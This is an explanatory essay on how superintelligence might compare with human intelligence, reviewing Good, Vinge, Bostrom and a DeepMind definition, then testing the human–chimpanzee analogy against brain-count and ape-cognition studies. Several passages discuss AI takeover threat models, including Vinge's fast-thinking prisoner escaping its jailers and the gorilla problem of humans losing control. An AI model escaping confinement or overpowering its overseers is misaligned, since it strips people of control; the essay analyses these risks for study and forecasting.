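# How superintelligence would compare with human intelligence: the rival models and what each implies for forecasts

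## What does it mean for a machine to be more intelligent than people?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of machine ability that would far exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, not just in a few such as chess. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s. Companies including OpenAI and Meta now openly aim to reach the stage before it, human-level AI, which would be about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks.

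People who forecast what comes after that stage disagree about what kind of machine to expect, as well as when. Some expect one that thinks much as we do, only faster, in more copies or to a higher degree. Others expect a gap like the one between a person and an ape. The terms for these possibilities developed piecemeal over sixty years, and writers often blur them. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes the literature for using "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the common name for human-level AI), "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably, which it says leaves forecasts resting on sometimes vague definitions.

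### Good's machine and Vinge's two kinds of superhumanity

"Ultraintelligence" is the oldest of these words. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, applied it to a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good then drew a consequence. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. (The proviso tends to get lost. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the passage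 and stops just before it.)

Good's definition compares the machine with a single person, though the cleverest one. It doesn't specify whether the machine would reach the same thoughts sooner or have thoughts that person would never reach.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished these possibilities in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He was disputing the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely find a way out. He called this fast-thinking kind of superintelligence "weak superhumanity".

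"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster, which is the weak kind. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what the strong kind would be, but he offered a comparison with animals. He suspected that a dog's mind would not arrive at human insight however fast it ran. He also thought that many speculations about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow. Later writers have inherited the problem that strong superhumanity is explained mostly by analogy, while weak superhumanity is clearly defined.

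### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence, the scheme most people now use. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter by Bostrom, compares these to a baker getting better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes, which is a fair first approximation.

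Speed superintelligence is a mind that does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, because four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of human thinking. Vinge had earlier called this idea "weak superhumanity".

Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Groups do best on jobs that divide into parts people can do and check separately. A hamburger chain is a simple example, though far below the threshold for superintelligence, because each restaurant's staff can work without waiting for the others. Bostrom sets that threshold so high that a world population 50% larger would not meet it. He gives the example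 of "MegaEarth", a planet that would meet it, with our technology and a million times our population. If one Newton or Einstein appears for every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

More minds and faster minds are not interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one person would.

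A quality superintelligence is a mind that can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, however long they take. Bostrom gives the example of people with congenital amusia, who cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but function normally in most other respects. They lack some specialised neural circuitry that other people have, rather than general intelligence. Bostrom infers that there may be talents no human brain supports, and that a mind with those talents could gain enormously, even with no more computing power than ours. To qualify, a machine's quality of intelligence must exceed ours by at least as much as ours exceeds that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

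It is easy to forget that Bostrom's standard for a difference in quality requires a gap between species. When the neuroscientist Christof Koch reviewed Bostrom's book for Scientific American (2015), he illustrated quality by comparing Einstein with a person with an intellectual disability, both of whom are human. Much of the dispute between the rival models is about whether a gap between species is a larger version of the differences between people or a different kind of thing.

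Chalmers would not count all three forms as gains in intelligence. He treats speed and intelligence as separate properties, so on his view making a system faster without changing anything else does not make it more intelligent. He reserves "superintelligence" for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If a faithful copy of an ordinary person's mind ran ten thousand times faster than the original, Bostrom would call it superintelligent, but Chalmers would call it human-level AI.

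### What each form can do, and what it can build

Bostrom then asks which form of superintelligence could achieve the most. The answer depends on whether we count only a system's direct reach, which is what it can do by itself, or also its indirect reach, which includes what it could do by first creating another kind of intelligence and putting that to work.

The three forms of superintelligence differ in which problems they can solve directly. Bostrom doubts that they have a definite ranking, since much depends on how fast the speed superintelligence is or how large the collective is. A speed superintelligence should excel at long chains of steps that have to happen in sequence, and a collective one at work that can be split up or that needs many perspectives and skills. Quality superintelligence is, "in some vague sense", the most capable, because it could solve problems that the others,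 for all practical purposes, could not. Bostrom expects these to be problems whose parts all depend on one another, so that they can't be solved or checked piece by piece. For instance, he doubts that an office building full of hack writers could match *In Search of Lost Time*.

All three forms, however, have the same indirect reach. Any of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two, and so could eventually accomplish whatever they can. A fast human-like mind that cannot solve some problem, for example, could build a mind of higher quality that can. Bostrom notes that present-day humanity also has this reach, if we can eventually create some form of superintelligence.

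The argument is sound if, as it assumes, minds of our own quality can produce a mind of higher quality given enough time or numbers. It also concerns only what is eventually possible. Bostrom adds that any form of superintelligence could create the other forms faster than we could create our first superintelligence. Equal indirect reach is therefore little help in predicting dates.

### How high to set the bar

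*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the most demanding of the recent working definitions. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This excludes systems such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman at only one board game. The paper uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which this report calls human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are, though they lack generality.

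They then put numbers on the "large groups". A superintelligence should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and culture available in 2010. It should also be faster, say by a factor of ten or more. Twenty thousand experts would do 200,000 years of work in ten years, and the machine would have to do better within one year, on virtually any problem.

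Genewein and colleagues limit people to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, so the standard for "better than humans" would otherwise keep changing. At the extreme, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by first inventing one and then giving it the task. Ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to do that. In Bostrom's terms, the comparison is with humanity's direct reach and deliberately excludes its indirect reach.

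This standard is far higher than outperforming one person. Bostrom's earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), required only an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and it explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. A machine that outclassed every living physicist, lawyer and novelist individually would meet the 1998 definition, but it could still achieve less than an entire research field does in a decade. Genewein and colleagues accept that there are intermediate levels, and that a system that matched experts across a broad set of tasks without exceeding them would arguably also be a form of superintelligence.

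Where the bar is set also affects the meaning of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In Bostrom's account, takeoff begins when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. The machine reaches a "civilization baseline" when it equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and takeoff ends when it is vastly beyond that. There may be a "crossover" during takeoff, after which the system's own work mainly drives its further improvement. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom's endpoint is beyond humanity as a whole and DeepMind's is a very large team, so two people could report takeoffs of different lengths for the same events.

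### Two pictures, and why a forecaster needs to choose

The chimpanzee comparison is the claim that superintelligence would be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees or other animals. On this view, the most important difference is in the quality of intelligence. The comparison is the basis for the "gorilla problem", the worry that we would come to depend on machines as gorillas now depend on us.

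On the general-capacity view, intelligence is one broad capacity that humans already have, and machines could have more of it, run it faster, or run more copies of it. *AI as IA* (2025) describes this as the typical way of explaining superintelligence, with "super" meaning just more of the same capacity.

Forecasters who have not chosen between these pictures may not know what they are forecasting. The scenario *AI 2027*, as the trade site DIGIT summarises it, has superintelligence arriving between December 2027 and the end of March 2028, and defines it as AI that is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. Somebody could accept those dates and still expect AI to reach DeepMind's threshold much later. Wording alone can change forecasts a lot. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of 1,714 AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines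 doing all tasks and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap probably also means that many respondents had no settled idea of what they were predicting.

The choice of model also decides which past cases count as evidence. If the chimpanzee comparison is right, the case to study is human evolution, in which fairly minor changes to the brain had enormous consequences. If superintelligence is more of the same, the growth of populations, organisations and computing power looks more relevant. The choice of evidence can greatly change a forecast of takeoff speed. Bostrom grants that the nearest historical parallels, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, took at least decades and mostly centuries or longer, so the base rate for a fast or moderate takeoff is zero. He still expects an explosive takeoff because he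 thinks the properties of machine minds are better evidence than the historical record.

Even forecasting methods assume some view of what intelligence is. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts how Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computing power it would take to train a human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and arrived at a median date of 2050 for human-level AI. This method makes sense if training computation is a reasonable measure of the intelligence it produces. It would be less useful for predicting what a qualitatively different mind could do, or when one might appear.

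Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Another decade at that pace would multiply it ten billion times. But they think the resulting growth in ability could be linear, exponential or anything in between, and they warn that superintelligence may be very different from what extrapolation from today's systems suggests. On the general-capacity view, a forecaster can at least hope to extend the curve, since it tracks more of something familiar. Anyone who accepts the chimpanzee comparison must also work out what to plot, and Genewein and colleagues say that no one has yet solved the problem of measuring general intelligence above the human level with a finite, practical test.

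## Why might superintelligence stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees?

Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws than ours, yet the survival of chimpanzees now depends mostly on what people do. Advocates of the chimpanzee comparison attribute this to human intelligence, and they expect a machine sufficiently more intelligent than us to leave us in a similar position.

### From the rise of humankind to the gorilla problem

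Vinge wrote that he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after superhuman machines arrived, and he chose the rise of humankind. He argued that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world. People can run "what-ifs" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would, he thought, take us into a period as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals. This argument is about speed, which is odd because Vinge considered speed the weaker kind of superhumanity. He also thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence of an ultraintelligent machine, which is that it would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

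Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with the same history, in which some "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" let our ancestors think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate culture far better than any other species. The Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that our fate would come to depend on the machines, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom also uses animals to set his standard for quality superintelligence. That standard requires the gap between humans and other animals to come from our brains and not just from our huge, connected societies, so he points to the skills of small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers.

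The phrase "gorilla problem" comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future except the one we allow them. The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes substantially more intelligent machines. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) explains the reasoning. Our intelligence gives us power over other species, and we are going to build systems more intelligent than we are, so we will have to retain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves.

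Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have pressed the comparison most insistently in recent years. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, in the words of AI Frontiers' summary (2025), that the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it. Their general case for a gap above humans rests on two claims. According to *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page of the book's online supplement, AI will probably at some point have whatever lets humans, and not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities, and at some point it will surpass us. Yudkowsky and Soares say that neither claim depends on special insight into how intelligence works.

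### The argument, premise by premise

These writers mostly present the comparison in passing. Put together, their texts support something like this:

1. A modest biological difference gave humans control of chimpanzees' future.
2. Nothing marks human intelligence as a ceiling.
3. Machines escape limits that biology sets on brains.
4. So a further gap of similar or greater effect is possible, this time with us on the lower side.

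The dispute over the first premise is about the word "modest", since hardly anyone doubts that humans control chimpanzees' future. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that neither has a special module for engineering. On this account, the main anatomical difference is that our brains are three or four times larger. Yudkowsky described a larger difference in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), where he wrote that we presumably differ from other primates "by whole complex adaptations" and called the chimpanzee a smaller brain running the previous generation of software. It matters which description is right, because new software might be much harder to come by than a bigger brain.

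The premise does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's argument we would not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet they survive only because we let them. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* It may be hard to say which of two siblings is smarter if one is better at composing and the other at writing novels, but it is silly to call them equal if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand.

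Advocates mostly defend the second premise by trying to shift the burden of proof. Russell asks what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. *How Smart Are Humans?* restates the common argument that the gap between animals and humans proves that the range of possible intelligence is wide, and that it would be very surprising if we were at the top. It then disputes the usual conclusion.

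Another argument is that humans may be close to the least intelligent creatures that could build a civilisation. A commenter on the forum post *Why do people think humans are stupid* notes that our ancestors built civilisations almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as the smartest of them were able to. The reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't show how much more intelligent than us something could be.

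François Chollet, the software engineer to whom Yudkowsky was replying, had drawn the opposite lesson from human geniuses, arguing that people with extraordinarily high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky answers with an argument from population genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand (½ to the power of ten) would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, and Einstein's brain was a good version of the design all humans share. If so, we can learn little from the best humans about what different machinery could do, and we can't conclude from them that much better machinery exists.

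Intelligence could also have a ceiling only a little above the human level. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, considers this possibility in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* In this scenario, an AI might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. It would be smarter than us in every area, but we could still contribute usefully to its decisions. Conitzer finds it implausible that we have nearly reached a maximum, given how recently humans appeared. This is a reason to doubt that there is a nearby ceiling, but it is far from proof that there isn't one.

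The third premise has the most quantitative support. According to *Superintelligence 5*'s summary of Bostrom, computer components run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. A machine can also keep adding components, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* notes that they take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

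But most of these advantages would make minds faster or more numerous, which people who hold the general-capacity view already expect. The better evidence for a gap like the one between species concerns software. Bostrom suggests that machines could have powerful dedicated systems, comparable to our visual system, for subjects in which we rely on slow general reasoning. Yudkowsky adds that evolution never produced steel bones or wheels for limbs because no series of small useful steps leads to them, whereas engineers use steel and wheels to build skyscrapers and cars. There may also be designs for minds that engineers could build but evolution could not reach, though nobody has yet named one.

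The conclusion is only that a further gap is possible. The claim that people could create one also assumes that we can build minds we don't understand. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this assumption in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI when they don't even understand intelligence?* by observing that natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding.

### Incomprehension, power and abruptness

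The predictions that superintelligence would baffle us, overpower us and arrive suddenly are separate, and each needs more support than the four steps above provide. Writers often infer all three from the possibility of a large gap.

To conclude that we could not understand a superintelligence, we need the premise that some of its important ideas would stay beyond us however well it explained them. Being unable to predict its strategies is not enough, because we might still understand them once they were explained. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. That person lacked knowledge but could presumably have learned the relation. In an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), a chimpanzee feels safe from humans up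 a tree because it could never predict arrows, ladders or helicopters. The chimpanzee could not learn the engineering either. The conclusion follows only if we would be in the chimpanzee's position rather than that of the person from 1517.

The conclusion about power holds only if gains in intelligence above the human level keep producing large gains in what a mind can achieve, even against opponents who have science, weapons and advance warning. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. Chollet doubted that exceptional intelligence brings proportionate power, because every mind is part of a larger system that limits it. Yudkowsky replied with a parody in which a sceptic asks how some "weird superchimp" could expand its economy faster than the ecology produces chimp food. The parody is effective against the claim that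 surroundings always hold a mind back, but it leaves open how much they would hold back a machine that has to deal with humans, who, unlike gorillas, can design their successors.

The jump would be abrupt only if there is a threshold on AI's path and development is fast enough to cross it quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one further neutron on average and runs away if it produces slightly more, even though the underlying physics barely changes. They think something similar happened to our ancestors, whose brains grew slightly bigger and better one step at a time until a giant gap opened. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* they add that nobody could have spotted the threshold just by looking at the brains.

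Their own figures make this argument hard to apply to AI. A three- or fourfold increase in size is common in AI development. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. Developers could therefore cross a threshold very quickly. But a thousandfold increase is also far larger than the difference between our brains and chimpanzees', which suggests that size alone is a poor guide to where a threshold might be. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they don't know where the threshold is, and that language and science may not act as thresholds for AIs, which had some knowledge of both from the start.

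The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related objection in a written debate with Yudkowsky. Ngo had once found it fairly compelling that AIs would take off quickly because humans had done so by biological standards. After looking into the specifics, he concluded that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human leap, and that no such shift would occur when people train AIs. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky had proposed making disputes like this more precise by having each side write down a curve for how much additional ability a given investment in cognition yields, and say which historical observations would refute it. He interprets human evolution as showing that larger brains brought increasing marginal returns over the last few million years, a view he repeats in the reply to Chollet.

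The three predictions don't have to be true together. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner could outmanoeuvre the jailers with ideas they would understand if they had the time. Yudkowsky and Soares say their case for catastrophe requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us, whether or not takeoff is fast. They believe a fast takeoff is fairly likely, and that the possibility is a reason to act early.

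### Ants, goldfish, dogs and gorillas

Replacing the chimpanzee with another animal changes what the comparison can support as well as its emphasis. Russell uses the gorilla, which is also fairly close to humans biologically, to draw attention to ancestry and dependence. Gorillas can see people, fear them and sometimes fight them off, but they have lost any say over their species' future.

Vinge uses his sped-up dog more narrowly, to distinguish the quality of a mind from its speed. Dogs live with people and follow some of their instructions, so a gap as large as the one between dogs and humans need not rule out communication or even a comfortable life. Vinge urged readers to think of the different ways we relate to animals.

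The gap between a human and a goldfish is so wide that the goldfish may not know there is a relationship. A goldfish in a bowl depends completely on its owner, whose purposes it cannot guess. Its brain has the same broad vertebrate plan as ours, but the two brains are very different.

Some writers compare humans with ants instead, which widens the gap, and they usually do so to suggest that a superintelligence might be indifferent to us. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that when we build a skyscraper on an ant heap, "we're not trying to kill the ants". Conitzer develops the comparison by imagining humans whom ants have somehow trained to serve them. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to be speared. The ants could not have foreseen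 this, and would not understand an anteater farm even if the humans tried to explain it. In another, the humans are allowed only to give information, and the colonies die of a fungus because the humans cannot explain infectious disease to ants.

Conitzer admits that the ant analogy is "very much broken" in some respects, since we are creating AI, whereas ants could never have created humans. He uses it to ask what success would look like if the gap were that large, and he suspects that many researchers who work on controlling superintelligence have a smaller gap in mind. The ant analogy is weaker evidence than the chimpanzee analogy that such a gap is coming, because ants and people are separated by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. It shows that minds can differ enormously, but it gives no reason to think that a small change could produce the difference.

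### A proof that large gaps can exist

Advocates generally don't claim to have measured the gap between humans and superintelligence. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky tests only whether Chollet's arguments against an intelligence explosion are valid, and explicitly leaves aside the case for one. He asks why a given argument doesn't also rule out humans performing much better than chimpanzees. Chollet had argued, for example, that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. If such constraints were enough to prevent large gaps in intelligence, they should have prevented the one between chimpanzees and humans.

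Used this way, the comparison is a counterexample, which is enough to defeat a general claim of impossibility. It is also a reply to the objection that intelligence is too complicated to put on a scale. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence isn't a simple scalar quantity and that capabilities can hit bottlenecks, but they point out that animal intelligence is just as complicated and a clear gap still opened.

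However, a counterexample cannot establish how likely or how large another gap would be, and Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes use it as if it could. After describing how a gap opened between our ancestors and other apes, they write that if it can happen with humans, "it can probably happen with AIs too". To justify "probably", they need some reason to think that the human case is typical of what happens as minds improve, and we have only one such case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post whose author calls it "underinformed musings", describes the record as showing a single qualitative divide between humans and all other animals, and leaves open whether there is a second divide above us.

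Their threshold argument also concerns a threshold that humans have already crossed. An AI that crossed it too, with a machine's speed and memory, might be formidable without standing to us as we stand to chimpanzees. For that comparison to hold, there would have to be another threshold beyond the one we crossed.

Some objections to a second gap pass Yudkowsky's test, which is to ask why the same argument wouldn't also rule out the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding (2020) argues that humans gained the ability to think and communicate in symbolic language, which chimpanzees lack entirely. He calls this a "zero-to-one" difference, and a step from nothing to something can happen only once. His objection passes the test because his explanation of the first gap is also his reason for doubting a second.

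## What actually separates humans from chimpanzees?

The likelihood of a gap between machines and humans like the one between humans and chimpanzees depends on what caused the earlier gap. If our ancestors pulled ahead because their brains grew, building larger machine brains could have a similar effect. If they pulled ahead because they began to pass knowledge down the generations, it is less clear how a machine could gain a similar advantage, since it will learn much of what we know at the outset. Biologists have looked for the cause by counting brain cells, and psychologists by giving apes and children the same tests.

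### A larger primate brain

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, roughly three times as much as a great ape's. Size alone can't explain our abilities, because an elephant's brain is two to three times heavier than ours and some whales' brains are four to six times heavier. Biologists therefore long divided an animal's brain mass by the mass they would expect in a mammal of its size. Humans scored highest on this ratio, at between 7 and 8. Herculano-Houzel (2009) notes in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that capuchin monkeys score much higher on it than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests, which is a reason to distrust the ratio.

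Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a Brazilian neuroscientist, counted neurons instead. Her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and uses it to estimate the number of neurons in the whole brain. Human brains averaged 86 billion. The rule that fits other primates predicts 93 billion for a brain of our size, so Herculano-Houzel concludes that ours is a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". A rodent brain of the same size would have only 12 billion, because rodents' neurons get larger as they become more numerous. In her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she estimates from the primate rule, rather than from a count, that chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons, about a third of our number.

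The human figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its fame suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of four men, and that a later study of five women's brains by the same method found an average of about 67 billion. He thinks the two studies support only a range of 61 to 99 billion for the average. Even the low end is more than twice the number predicted for chimpanzees.

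It is harder to show that the number of neurons explains ability. Herculano-Houzel had predicted that humans would have more neurons than any other animal, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human number. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. In *The human advantage* (2016), Herculano-Houzel locates our advantage in the cerebral cortex, where we have about 16 billion neurons. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* The cortex is a sensible place to look, but cortical neurons became the preferred measure after a simpler one had failed, which is reason for some suspicion. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, the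 evidence that neuron counts make an outstanding contribution to cognitive performance is ambiguous even among primates.

Another possibility is that one region grew out of proportion. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old estimate that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. However, Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) reports that Mariana Gabi and colleagues found no relative increase in the number of prefrontal neurons.

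So far, the cell counts support the first premise of the chimpanzee comparison, that the biological difference was modest. Our brains have more of the usual parts in roughly the usual proportions. But the counts don't show how the cells connect or what they compute, so they can't rule out Yudkowsky's idea that we also run newer software.

### Does this favour larger artificial networks?

Human evolution could be read as a precedent for enlarging a neural network. Evolution roughly tripled a standard primate brain and produced a species that can do physics. Herculano-Houzel gives this reading some support. She expects ability to grow much faster than the number of neurons because neurons work in combination, perhaps with a jump when the number passes some critical point.

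She also notes that a gorilla should have about three times as many neurons as a baboon, the same ratio as between humans and gorillas. The earlier tripling produced nothing like science. The brain data don't show whether the returns to size increase steeply beyond some point or something other than size made the difference in our case.

The analogy has other weaknesses. A neuron has thousands of connections, and a network's parameters correspond more closely to those connections than to the neurons themselves. Developers can also enlarge a network without changing its training data, whereas our ancestors' brains, childhoods and social lives all changed together. Herculano-Houzel warns that a relation that holds across species need not hold within one, and she sees no justification for inferring that people with larger brains have more neurons or are cleverer. Applying the relation to artificial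 networks requires an even larger extrapolation than applying it within our species.

Herculano-Houzel's data on energy may be more useful to a forecaster. A primate brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, so ours uses about 516, a quarter of the body's total. Adding 60 billion neurons to an ancestor with a brain the size of an orangutan's would have required another 360 kilocalories a day, and great apes already spend much of the day feeding. She suggests that our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes food quicker to eat and yields more energy from it. If she is right, the energy other apes could get from food limited the size of their brains, and we can't infer from the size of their brains or ours that extra neurons would bring no benefit. Data centres need energy too, but their supply isn't limited by the hours an animal can spend feeding.

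### The same tests for children and apes

Counting cells can only suggest what an animal can do. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested behaviour directly to decide between two explanations of human ability. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, larger brains make us better at all kinds of thinking, so even young children should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, which children use to acquire everything else. Young children should then be ahead on social tasks but not yet on physical ones.

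The researchers gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees with an average age of 10, and 32 orangutans with an average age of 6. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as cups changed places, choosing the larger of two amounts, and working out which cup held food from the rattle it made. The social tasks included following somebody's gaze and learning a trick by watching. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes one of these, in which an experimenter showed how to get a prize out of a tube. Children copied the method, while apes bit the tube and tried to break it. Herrmann and colleagues recorded these proportions of correct responses:

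| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach food | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading goals and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The cultural hypothesis predicts this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with a uniform human advantage. But the social average depends heavily on learning by watching, which was tested in only three trials. Without that scale, the gap between children and chimpanzees would shrink from 38 points to 20. The children also beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about physical causes, such as inferring from the rattle where the food was (85% against 61%). Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctively human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes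 in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. That would be much closer to a general ability, and obviously useful for science.

Human adults would presumably do far better than chimpanzees at the physical tasks, so humans must gain that lead after the age of two and a half. On the cultural account, they gain it by learning from others. But children's brains also keep growing for many years after that age, and this experiment could not separate the effects of learning from those of brain growth.

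Researchers have since used the battery widely. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* counts ten more primate species, and a separate group of chimpanzees, that have taken all or part of it. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that bonobos compare with children much as chimpanzees do, and finds that ravens perform about as well as great apes.

*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 13 macaques and 5 baboons mostly matched the apes, despite having much smaller brains. Chimpanzees did better at some physical tasks, largely because no monkey managed to use the stick, but the macaques outscored them at reading goals and gaze. Schmitt and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between brain size and intelligence. They also caution that the social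 tasks may have been too hard, and the physical ones too easy, to show real differences. The same doubt applies to the original study, because equal scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence of equal ability if the test can't be used to distinguish macaques from chimpanzees.

A more fundamental objection is that the children and the apes grew up differently. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, examined nine studies that reported a human advantage in social understanding, including the one by Herrmann and colleagues. They found that the groups in the Herrmann study differed in testing environment, relevant experience, recruitment, procedure and age, as well as in species. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over, and most of the apes had not. Leavens and colleagues also report that two apes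 in an earlier study of pointing, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up in human surroundings and did about as well as the children, which the average for all the apes had concealed. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* adds that experimenters usually play with children before a test to put them at ease, but rarely do so with apes.

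Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, and the children were shyer than the apes around new people and objects. Two apes are also a very small sample. Still, the objection is strong enough that nobody should assume the social scores measure only what evolution gave each species. Some of the difference probably comes from upbringing. Advocates of the cultural account can accept that more easily than most, since they think upbringing explains most of what human adults can do.

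### Do chimpanzees have better memories?

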